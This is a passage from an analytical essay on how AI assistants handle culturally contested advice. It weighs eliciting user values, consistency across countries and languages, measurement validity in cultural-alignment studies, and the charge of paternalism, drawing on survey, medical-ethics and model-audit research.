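If labels are such weak evidence, an assistant could ask users about their values. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, describe demographic traits as only indirect proxies for the values behind people's answers, and build personas from answers to value questions instead. Sorensen and colleagues found that value profiles mostly predicted people's ratings better than demographics did, and that a person's own past ratings predicted new ones better still. Even sorting people into just two clusters by their values kept more than half of the usable information on two of the four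 large datasets.

A single question could do a lot for the job decision. Suppose the assistant asks, "Do you feel you owe it to your parents to live near them?" Assume that 90% of the people who would stay say yes, as do 20% of everyone else (both figures are invented). If the assistant then recommends staying to those who say yes and taking the job to those who say no, it matches the views of

0.9 × 45% + 0.8 × 35% = 68.5%

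of users across P and Q, compared with 55% for the label alone. Once it has the answer, knowing the label as well doesn't improve the guess at all, because the best recommendation after each reply is the same in both populations. Real labels may add a little more than this, since Sorensen and colleagues generally got their best predictions from profiles and demographics together.

Answering one question takes a few seconds, but a long questionnaire would drive people away, so an assistant should ask only when the answer would change its advice.

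The wording of the question also affects the answer. If the assistant asks a yes-or-no question about whether the user owes it to their parents, a user who thinks the whole family should decide can't say so. Asking about the user's own values can also get a different answer from asking what is proper. In Borah and colleagues' study, participants in Brazil and India were more willing to follow a personal preference than to call doing so socially appropriate, while those in the United States and South Africa leaned slightly the other way. An assistant giving advice should ask about the user's own values.

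Privacy may be the most serious problem with asking users about their views. Questions about religion, sexuality or family loyalty create sensitive records, and many people share a phone with relatives. A daughter who disagrees with her parents may give the answer they would accept, in case they read it. The assistant would then be wrong about some of the same dissenters that culture labels misdescribe, and it would be more confident in the mistake.

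The evidence for asking is also indirect. Sorensen and colleagues inferred profiles from ratings, and Abels and colleagues used survey answers to simulate populations. Neither study tested whether advice improves when an assistant first questions the person who wants it. Such a study should include people who can't answer the assistant's question. Someone deciding about a job abroad may be asking for advice because they don't know what they owe their parents. If the assistant made them answer yes or no, it would base its advice on an answer they were unsure of. Giving them the arguments for each answer would help them more.

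## Consistency: who gets the same advice

Suppose two coworkers from P both get job offers abroad and ask the same assistant whether to go. It tells one to go and the other to stay. If they compare answers, they will probably suspect a fault. If one of them came from Q, they might attribute the difference to culture instead.

Consistent advice can mean three things. An adviser is consistent across users if different people who ask the same question get the same answer. It is consistent on repetition if the same person gets the same answer when they ask again. It is consistent in principle if it applies the same standard to everyone's circumstances, even when that leads to different answers.

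### Two users, or one user twice

A distributional adviser that draws its answers gives two users from P the same advice with probability 0.38, which is also the chance that a drawn answer matches a user's own view. If one user is from P and the other from Q, and the adviser matches each to their own population, the probability is

Σ pᵢqᵢ = (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.32,

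where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of P and Q that give answer i.

Coworkers from different populations therefore hear different advice 68% of the time. Most of this disagreement comes from the random draw, since two users from P already hear different advice 62% of the time, and two users from Q 56%. Subtracting the average of those two figures from 68% leaves 9 percentage points. This remainder always equals ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², so it depends only on how far apart the two populations are.

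The same arithmetic applies to one person who asks twice. A user from P gets the same answer both times with probability 0.38, and the same answer three times in a row with probability 0.16. Anyone who dislikes the first recommendation can ask again. A developer could store each user's draw so that the adviser repeats its answer to that user, but two users from P would still get the same answer only 38% of the time.

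An adviser steered to the majority view of each user's population tells everyone from P to go and everyone from Q to stay. A user gets the same advice every time if the adviser relies on a saved value profile, but may not if it guesses the user's population. If it correctly places a user in Q in 80% of conversations and wrongly places them in P in the rest, two conversations lead to the same advice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

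The table gives the chance of getting the same advice, assuming that each design works perfectly.

| | Two users from P | One from P, one from Q | One user from P, asking twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single default answer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Steered to the majority view of the user's population | 1 | 0 | 1, if the label stays the same |
| Overton, with one global window | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distributional, drawn from the user's population | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

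The single default scores well because post-training narrows the model's answers, even though the raters disagreed. The Overton adviser scores 1 partly because it recommends nothing. It loses some consistency with local windows, because at a 25% threshold users from P see two views and users from Q see one. Reporting the shares of opinion is as consistent as the global window, as long as everyone sees the figures for both populations.

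More agreement isn't always better. Suppose a brother and sister from Q both have job offers abroad, and their parents need one child nearby. The steered adviser tells both to stay, so one of them gives up a job unnecessarily. If the adviser draws its answers at random, there is a 4% chance that it tells both to take the job. An adviser with information about both offers would tell them that one should stay, and might then advise them differently.

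### One principle, different answers

The principle "go if your parents will be looked after" supports taking the job for a user whose parents have good home care and a pension, but staying for a user whose parents depend on their children for care and income. An adviser that tells both users to take the job is consistent across users but doesn't follow the principle.

An assistant that gives different advice in two countries may still be applying the same moral principles. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tests six leading models in nine languages, using moral dilemmas in which the acceptable choice depends on how well institutions work. Its hypothesis is that a language carries traces of the institutions where people speak it, and that models pick these up in training. If that is right, some differences in advice between languages could come from applying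 one principle to different circumstances. But language would still be a poor guide to any one user's circumstances. Spanish speakers, for example, live under many different pension systems. An adviser can instead ask whether the parents have a pension.

An adviser that steers by values applies different standards to different users, basing its advice on duty for one and on independence for another. It is consistent only in following a more general principle, such as "advise people from the framework they accept." Someone who thinks everyone owes their parents care will not consider that consistent. An Overton adviser avoids the problem if it connects each view to the facts that would favor it, because those connections are the same for every user.

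Drawing answers at random does worst on consistency, because two users with the same circumstances and values can get opposite recommendations. Advice isn't scarce in the way that school places can be, so the adviser has no need to ration it by lottery. This weakens the defence that both users had the same chance of each answer, since equal chances are fair when there isn't enough of something for everyone.

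### A test with twelve countries

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested whether a commercial assistant changes its advice when users say where they live. The constitution is the set of written principles that Anthropic, Claude's developer, uses to train it. During training, the model evaluates and revises its own answers against those principles.

Pourdavood chose 55 of 353 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, because countries differ strongly on them. These questions cover moral issues, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and economics. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each five times as a survey question, using the original answer scale.

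Each question also became a request for advice. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a father whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The father's parents want him to say it is wrong, and his wife wants to support their son. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with the opening "I'm writing to you from [country]." The countries were Sweden, Germany, the United States, Australia, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. This produced 715 pieces of advice.

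A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 read each reply alongside the original survey question and rated where the advice fell on the survey scale. It also recorded whether the reply recommended one side outright, discussed several views but leaned toward one, balanced them evenly, deferred to the user's culture or values, or refused. A human coder checked 40 replies. The human's ratings differed from the model's by 0.18 scale points on average, and the two agreed on the type of reply in 39 cases.

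The comparison with national profiles uses the survey answers, not the advice. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with average opinion in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States ranked 14th (0.77), and Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28) had the lowest correlations.

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages. This is less extreme than it sounds, because it compares one respondent with averages. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Some people in that country must also have answered 10, because its average would otherwise be 9 or lower.

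Stating a country barely changed the advice. The average shift was 0.11 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small, and no country's shift was statistically significant. The average could hide some changes, because a higher number means a more permissive answer on some questions and a less permissive one on others, and shifts can cancel out.

For the 11 countries with survey data, the coded position didn't change in 407 of 545 comparisons (75%). Of the 138 that changed, 83 moved toward the country's surveyed opinion and 55 moved away from it. Claude answered each version of a request only once, so some of these changes may just be the variation one user would see by asking the same question twice.

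Pourdavood concludes that the stated country changed the framing of the advice but not its substantive position. The evidence for the second part is better. Framing varied a great deal by topic: 80% of replies on gender and family recommended one side outright, compared with 13% on moral issues. But the mix was largely the same for every country, and only 3.5% of all replies deferred to the user's culture or values. Users in Egypt and Sweden therefore got much the same recommendation, delivered in much the same way. (An adviser that did tailor its wording around a fixed conclusion could end up persuading people instead of adapting to them.)

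The study's findings may not hold for current versions of Claude. Anthropic has since replaced Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose survey answers closely matched Sonnet's. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic also replaced its 2023 constitution with a much longer, 79-page document in January 2026, after both models came out.

Pourdavood worked alone and wrote only one version of each advice request. The same model wrote and coded the advice, so it might have missed its own biases. The human check makes simple coding errors unlikely, but Pourdavood notes that the human coder shared the model's Western perspective.

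The country cue may be the most important weakness. It is a single sentence naming Bangladesh, with no details about the user's relatives, religion or legal position. A real user would probably mention some of these, and Claude might then respond differently. Pourdavood treats the result as a lower bound on how far users can steer the model.

Jeripity Venkata's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to contradict this result. Two models scored the advice on ten dilemmas from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). When the English prompts differed only in the country named, the average was 3.05 for India and 4.40 for Germany. But the scoring models also knew the user's country, so they may have graded similar replies differently. For Claude alone, the 95% interval for the effect of naming a country included zero. The two studies may therefore agree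 about Claude, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini probably did respond to the country named.

### The same question in another language

A user's language gives an assistant a cue even when the user doesn't name a country. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample was divided about equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 languages people use most on Claude's website.

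Claude labeled each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in each reply. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user had expressed, then looked for groups of values that tended to appear together and found four axes.

| Axis | Strongest lean toward the first | Strongest lean toward the second |
|---|---|---|
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution | Arabic | English |
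| Warmth or rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor about uncertainty or polished execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Together, the four axes capture 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed, so most of the differences between conversations lie outside them. The 15% measures how well four numbers summarize 339 labels, not how much of the variation language explains.

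Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who may come away with different impressions of how good it is. The study doesn't show that Claude would approve the plan in one language and reject it in the other, so the difference could be only in framing. But people use feedback to decide whether to go ahead, so a Hindi speaker who hears mostly encouragement might borrow money that a Russian speaker who hears a list of corrections would not.

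Anthropic says it doesn't know how much of this variation is desirable. Some of it may suit the conversational norms of each language, but some may come from uneven training data that leaves certain language communities with worse service. The constitution doesn't specify how values should vary by language, and Anthropic says deciding this would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

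The measurements are also open to some doubt. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, so it was assessing its own responses and those of two closely related models. Anthropic checked the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule out that the labels themselves depend on the language. People who write to Claude in Hindi may also differ from those who write in Russian in ways the researchers didn't control for.

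*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) avoids that last problem with a controlled experiment. It tested nine models in English and Chinese, varying the language of the question separately from the language the model reasoned in. Changing the reasoning language shifted moral verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, about twice the 3.5-point shift from changing the language of the question. A bilingual user could therefore get different verdicts on the same dilemma, depending on the language of the question or of the model's reasoning. Respect for cultural differences can't justify this, because the user has the same values in both languages.

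A small test of a dilemma much like the job question shows that advice can vary on repetition even when its substance doesn't. In *The Missing Sentence*, the blogger pakesmichael asked versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, in Chinese, what a 28-year-old in Shenzhen should do when aging parents want them to come home. All 25 replies gave the same practical plan, which included negotiating two or three more years in the city and visiting more often.

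The framing was less consistent. One reply from Kimi K3, a Chinese model, suggested that the user might be resisting out of pride, while another said there would be no shame in going home. None of its five replies said the decision was the user's own, but 18 of the 20 from the other models did. These results are only suggestive, because the test used one question and the blogger, who doesn't read Chinese, relied on Claude to help design and score it.

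### How far to trust the measurements

All of this evidence depends on the assumption that researchers can measure the values in a model's answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found serious problems with that assumption. They gave the models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

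The answer options offered could even create an apparent bias. Earlier work found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose between them. When Khan and colleagues added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison among 11 countries.

When the models were prompted to answer as people from particular countries would, their answers were on average 6.1 times as far from real people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. By this measure, real answers from another country would have been a better substitute for a country's opinion than the steered model's answers.

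Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separated two sources of instability. They gave 12 models ten survey questions and calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the spread in a model's answers when the same prompt is run repeatedly, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the models' average answers. (Despite its name, σ_culture compares models, not countries.) If the ratio is above 1, the noise is larger than the typical difference between models. This happened for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question.

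Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer to the homosexuality question in 25 of 29 reworded versions. Sonnet 4 gave Pourdavood a 10 on that question in all five runs, but the wording was identical each time. These results don't conflict, since the models are different versions. They suggest that researchers should test consistency by rewording questions as well as repeating them, because users who ask again seldom use exactly the same words.

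Some broad findings hold despite these problems. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on a map of cultural values fell in the half associated with self-expression, including models developed in China. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and found that scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale depending on factors such as the topic or the role the model played, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. It is therefore safer to compare how individualist two assistants are than to say how close either one's values are to Germany's.

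An audit of whether an adviser treats countries differently should first measure how much its advice to the same person varies when requests are repeated and reworded. Only disagreement beyond that level can be due to the country. In the job question, users from P and Q disagree 68% of the time under the adviser that samples its answers, and only 9 percentage points of that could be due to the country.

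### Identical advice or equally good advice

Pourdavood describes two views of an assistant that gives everyone the same advice. A universalist sees this consistency as a strength, because users everywhere get advice based on equality and individual autonomy. Pluralists consider it a limitation, because it assumes that one set of values suits every context and overlooks people's actual circumstances.

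The case for identical advice is strongest when different advice would mean treating some users worse. In one of Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas, a woman married for six months says that her husband, supported by both families, expects her to leave her job. She doesn't want to. If an assistant told women in this position to keep working when they wrote from Germany and to give in when they wrote from India, the women in India would have good reason to call this discrimination, even if the company called it cultural sensitivity.

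Identical advice is also easier to check, because anyone can send the same question with two country names and compare the replies. Checking whether different advice is equally good requires a standard of good advice, and people in P and Q disagree about that standard. So a company that serves some countries badly could excuse the difference as adaptation.

OpenAI has adopted part of this position. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that adapting ChatGPT to a country may change its language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts." This rule is sensible for facts, but it leaves most of the dispute open, because two users can accept the same facts about a job offer and still disagree about what to do.

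Defenders of equally good advice can answer that the same words have different consequences in different places. "Support your son openly" may be good advice to the father in Sweden, but it could endanger the son in a country where the police arrest gay men. An adviser equally concerned for both sons would tell the second father to support his son in private and be careful about which relatives he tells.

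Identical advice can also suit some populations much better than others, which is the equal-service argument for steering. Choosing a different single answer to the job question doesn't solve this, because the only answer that matches P and Q equally is "negotiate a delay," at 20% each, and it is also the worst match overall.

*Living constitutions* (2026) applies a similar argument to the documents that shape a model's values. It criticizes Claude's newer constitution for tying its values together so closely that others can't easily adapt part of it, and it sketches a Danish constitution based on existing law and traditions. Danes could then choose their own standard, but everyone in Denmark would still share it. Danes who disagree about family duty would be in the same position as P and Q.

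An adviser that gives two users different advice should be able to name a circumstance or a stated value that explains the difference, and should give the same advice to anyone else in that position. It could point out that one user's parents have nobody else to care for them, but not merely that the user is from India, although a law that applies in India might count. Steering by values that users have stated can pass this test, but steering by a culture label alone fails. Sampling answers at random from the range of views in a population also fails, because nothing about the users explains why their advice differs.

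Passing the test wouldn't show that the advice was equally good. To show that, researchers would have to find out how the advice worked for the people who received it. Anthropic suggests asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and relating the answers to the values Claude expressed. Comparing the results across languages would be a start, though people in different countries may use rating scales differently.

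The test is hardest to apply when the relevant circumstance is itself unfair. Suppose two women have husbands who want them to stop working. If they refuse, one may face a few unpleasant dinners, while the other could lose her home and her children. An adviser equally concerned for both might tell the first to keep her job and the second not to refuse openly yet. A universalist will object that the second husband's threats have shaped the advice. The adviser can partly answer this by supporting both women's wish to work and changing only the plan, so that the second woman first saves some money and learns her legal rights. Sometimes no plan would make refusing safe, and the adviser must then choose between giving both women the same recommendation and protecting the second.

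## Paternalism: whose judgment the advice respects

An AI adviser might avoid telling the woman who could lose her home that she has a legal right to keep her job, so that she won't refuse her husband and get hurt. Philosophers call this paternalism, because the adviser has decided for her how much risk to take.

Gerald Dworkin sets out a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically toward another when three conditions hold:

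- an act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy
- the other person hasn't consented to it
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good

The adviser that stays silent about the law meets all three. One that recommends agreeing for now but explains both the danger and her rights doesn't meet the first, because she can still weigh the risk herself.

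Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which interferes with their ends. Suppose a user wants to earn money abroad for their parents and is about to sign with a recruiter who cheats workers. An adviser that hid the recruiter's address would be practicing weak paternalism, since this serves the user's own goal. It would be practicing strong paternalism if it hid a good job offer because grown children ought to stay near their parents. People in P and Q mostly disagree about ends, so an adviser that overrules a user on the job question is usually practicing strong paternalism, which is harder to justify.

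An AI adviser controls which facts and arguments its users read, though it can't stop them from acting. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defends interfering with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good (roughly, so that they end up with better beliefs). In the standard example, which comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, American courts keep some kinds of evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. Pritchard (2013) discusses this example at length in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*.

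Judges can defend keeping some evidence from juries because they know something about which evidence misleads people. *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* argues that anyone who manages other people's inquiry needs to be in an unusually strong epistemic position, and that most would-be paternalists aren't. A developer may well be in that position when the question is whether a cancer cure is fake, but it is hard to see how a developer could be in that position when the question is what children owe their parents.

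### Whether advice can be paternalistic when people can ignore it

Tsai argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic if the speaker does it out of distrust in that person's capacity to recognize or weigh them, and that it can then be insulting and intrusive. This challenges the obvious defense of any AI adviser, that users can ignore it. Many philosophers accept a version of that defense because giving people reasons seems to respect their ability to think. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that persuasion can be objectionable, but says it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) also replies to Tsai, arguing that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is so in the epistemic sense.

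The 2017 version is the easiest to apply to AI, because nobody has to work out a program's motives. By that standard, an adviser shouldn't keep arguing with a user who only wants help with the refusal letter, although a one-sentence mention that the employer might hold the post for a year is probably welcome.

Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, uses video recordings of consultations at a Norwegian hospital to draw a finer distinction between recommending, convincing and persuading. A doctor who recommends a treatment gives a professional opinion and leaves the choice to the patient. A doctor who convinces a patient changes what the patient wants by giving reasons. A doctor who persuades, in Fleisje's sense, gets the patient to consent while the patient still wants something else. In one recording, a man who needed a kidney stone operation asked for general anesthesia because he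 dreaded the spinal needle. The doctor listened to his fears but argued for the spinal block, and when he asked about general anesthesia again, she kept arguing until he hesitantly gave in.

Among the kinds of influence that Fleisje compares, only seeking a patient's consent without trying to change what they want counts as generally paternalistic, because it dismisses the patient's preference and may lead to a treatment they don't want. This can be true even when the doctor makes no threats, tells no lies and leaves the patient free to refuse. An AI adviser rarely learns whether a user has changed their mind or just given in, but it can treat a preference the user has stated twice as settled and stop arguing.

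Users may also find AI advice harder to ignore than the defense assumes. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, family doctors and public research institutions are the only institutions or actors people trust more than their AI chatbots.

### The charge against each design

Critics can accuse an Overton adviser of giving users alternatives they didn't ask for, on the theory that deliberating is good for them. The best reply is that extra information leaves all the users' options open. Dworkin says that a warning label on a cigarette pack doesn't interfere with any smoker's liberty or autonomy, and the same seems true of a paragraph about the case for taking the job.

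Giving everyone the same paragraph also helps. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that state paternalism has an advantage over paternalism between individuals, partly because general laws discriminate less between people and so carry less risk of stigma. Similarly, a user from Q has less reason to feel insulted by an alternative view if users from P see it too than if the adviser adds it only for people from Q.

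The reply is weaker when a user asks for a recommendation and the adviser refuses to give one. If the developer's reason is that users ought to think for themselves, the refusal meets Dworkin's third condition, and the user clearly hasn't consented. The refusal probably doesn't interfere with the user's autonomy, since nobody has a right to a chatbot's opinion, but it does replace the user's judgment about what kind of help they need with the developer's.

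Steerable pluralism faces the more serious charge of keeping views from people. A user from Q who asks whether to take the job may hear only reasons that start from family duty. If the developer left out the case for taking it because it might unsettle people from Q, that is epistemic paternalism. If the developer only wanted the answers to score well on fidelity to Q, the third condition for paternalism is not met, but the user still knows just as little about the other side.

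Consent is the best defense against paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) argues for AI that actively helps people flourish, but warns that such AI can become paternalistic if it has hidden moral assumptions or pushes users toward a narrow set of values. It contrasts "consented guidance," where users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition," where someone else sets the goals. The Catholic user who asked for the Church's teaching has consented to such guidance. Users have not consented when the adviser assumes their tradition from a surname or follows operator instructions hidden from them.

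A distributional adviser that samples its answers from a population's opinions puts other people's judgments in place of the user's. It does so mainly to preserve the shares of opinion in that population, not for the user's good, so it isn't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense. This may be a worse way to treat someone who wants help, since a paternalist at least has that person's interests in mind.

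The adviser could reply that it hides nothing, provided it tells users how it chose. It could honestly say, "I picked this answer at random, in proportion to what people in P think," and a user could treat the answer as one opinion from P. But few people would want advice chosen this way. If the adviser instead reports what share of P holds each view, the charge mostly disappears, because other people's judgments become information that the user can weigh or ignore.

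### When a person's framework reflects constraint

Some people want little because they have learned to expect little, and philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought of abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Nussbaum argues that such preferences are a poor guide to what society owes a person. She proposes a list of central capabilities, such as bodily integrity, that every society should secure for everyone. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that the list gives people options without forcing anyone to use them.

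In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns against concluding that people with adaptive preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who defers to her husband may be making the best of bad options. For Khader, a preference is a cause for concern if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and would probably change under better ones. She wants outsiders to work out any remedy with the person.

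Suppose a user writes, "A wife should stop working when her husband asks her to. Help me write my resignation." An adviser steered to her stated framework would simply write the letter, which could leave her without help if she is under pressure. One that applied Nussbaum's list directly might tell her that she is a victim of injustice, which could insult her if she has a considered view of marriage.

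Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes between judgments that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own outlook and judgments that are mistaken by a standard wholly outside it. If the woman has also mentioned that she wants to pay for her daughter's schooling, resigning may be a mistake by her own standards. The adviser can point this out without rejecting anything she believes.

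The adviser could also write the resignation letter, mention that some employers grant unpaid leave, and ask whether she would want to stay if her husband didn't mind. That question puts Khader's test about better conditions in everyday words. If she says yes, she may want help with a different plan; otherwise, she already has the letter. Deferring to her is respectful when she knows the alternatives and could act on them, but it is closer to abandonment if the adviser writes the letter without mentioning signs of threats in her messages.

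The adviser can't tell from a few sentences of text whether a woman is acting on her own convictions or under pressure, and it will often guess wrong. If one in ten women who send this message is under pressure (an invented figure), an adviser that challenges everyone's values offends nine women to reach one. A short question would take those nine a few seconds to answer, but it could endanger the tenth if her husband reads her messages.

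Constraint also shapes preferences outside traditional cultures. A user from P who says, "I was never that close to my parents anyway," may have come to think so because there is no work near home. An adviser that looks for adaptive preferences only in Q treats P's values as the ones people hold when they are free.

### What doctors learned about telling the truth

Doctors have faced a version of this problem for decades. In 1961, 90% of American physicians in one survey didn't tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, cite these figures and ask whether everyone wants the new policy.

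Researchers interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The questions described a patient whose cancer had spread and couldn't be cured.

| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
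| The doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Most Korean Americans (57%) and many Mexican Americans (45%) thought the family should decide about life support. At least 90% of each group wanted the doctor to tell the family the truth, so the groups disagreed about whether the doctor should tell the patient too.

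Most writers on this change describe the doctors' earlier silence as paternalistic, but Blackhall and colleagues argue that insisting on disclosure can be paternalistic too. A doctor who makes a patient hear a prognosis and decide alone, against the patient's deepest values, still assumes that the doctor knows best.

The survey doesn't support disclosure rules based on ethnicity. A doctor who always disclosed the diagnosis would have matched the views of about 72% of respondents. Following the majority in each ethnic group would have raised that only to 73%, because the rule would change only for Korean Americans, who split almost evenly. For the prognosis, following each group's majority makes more difference, raising the match from 54% to 62%, but more than a third of respondents would still have a doctor who did the opposite of what they thought right.

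Views also varied within groups. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and mixed more with English-speaking Americans favored telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 52% of those under 81 favored it, compared with 25% of those 81 or over. All these answers were about what doctors should do for a patient in general, so they don't show what each person would have wanted for themselves.

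Blackhall and colleagues therefore recommend asking patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions themselves, or would rather leave this to their family. They cite *Offering Truth* (1993), by the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman. If a patient's son begs the doctor to say nothing, Freedman proposes that the doctor ask the patient how much they want to know and follow the answer, without first promising the son silence or announcing the diagnosis.

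Later work supports asking the patient instead of relying on the family. Tse, Chong and Fok (2004), in *Breaking bad news*, report that many Chinese families object to telling the patient and that doctors often follow the family's wishes, although a population study in Hong Kong found that most people wanted the information. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* describes a curriculum that teaches clinicians to ask patients of every culture about their preferences.

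### What carries over to an AI adviser

An AI adviser can also ask users what kind of help they want. When someone asks about the job abroad, it could reply, "Would you like my recommendation, the arguments on each side, or help with something you've already decided?" This avoids guessing the user's preference from a label, and it answers much of the charge of paternalism against each design because the user has agreed to the form of the advice. A user's answer can change, as a patient's can, so the adviser should ask again if the conversation changes direction.

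The parallel is also weaker because users lose less by declining the other side's arguments than patients lose by declining a diagnosis. A doctor knows something the patient doesn't, but on the job question the adviser has no hidden answer to disclose, and the user can easily find the arguments elsewhere. The adviser should offer this choice only on questions of value. If the user has misunderstood the visa rules, the adviser should say so without asking first.

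Asking is also easier for an AI adviser than for a doctor. A doctor who asks, "How much do you want to know?" has probably revealed that the news is bad, but offering someone the case for staying reveals nothing. But a patient can hand the decision to a daughter at the bedside, who can talk to the doctor. A user who thinks the whole family should decide can't do this, because the adviser usually hears from only one member. The most it can do is suggest a family conversation and help prepare for it.

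Duncan (2025) notes in *I Thought We Were Friends!* that friends may offer advice and tell hard truths when a mere acquaintance may not. A family doctor who has treated someone for twenty years may have earned some of that standing. A chatbot in its first conversation with a user probably hasn't, which is another reason for it to ask whether the user wants to hear unwelcome arguments before giving them.

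### What people want from an AI adviser

If an adviser made this offer, people's answers would probably differ a lot. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed what 1,500 people in the PRISM survey wrote when asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Eighteen percent objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. Only 10% asked for things like multiple viewpoints or respect for all cultures, and 12% asked for customization, including answers that fit their religious views. About 1% said they didn't want personalization.

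These figures reflect what came to mind first, so the 10% does not measure how many people would like to see several views. The survey question also invited people to describe how an AI should adapt to different settings, which probably raised the figure for customization.

Respondents from Sub-Saharan Africa were 8 percentage points less likely to ask for diverse viewpoints, and those from the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for customization. But the regional comparison was exploratory, all the respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the sample covered little of the Global South. A developer shouldn't set defaults for whole regions from these results.

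The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about civic matters. Respondents strongly preferred AI that helped them understand the issues and make their own informed choices. Yet 36.6% also agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, so people can want to decide for themselves and still be quite willing to defer to AI.

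An experiment on personal dilemmas produced a more surprising result. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom fill in a values questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used the questionnaire to work out which option each person's values favored. In one dilemma, someone has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the advisers argued as follows:

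- The first recommended the party, because being there shows care.
- The second also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the person's reputation.
- The third recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When choosing which adviser they wanted to ask, 40% of the time participants picked the third kind, which shared their values but recommended the other option, compared with 31% for the first kind and 29% for the second. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value alternatives based on what they already care about. If so, users from Q might welcome an argument for taking the job that starts from duty to parents, such as that they could send money home.

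A simpler explanation is that some of the 40% may just have picked the adviser who agreed with them. The researchers inferred the favored option from the questionnaire and didn't ask participants what they would do. Two of the three advisers always recommended that option, so anyone who preferred the other option had only one adviser to choose.

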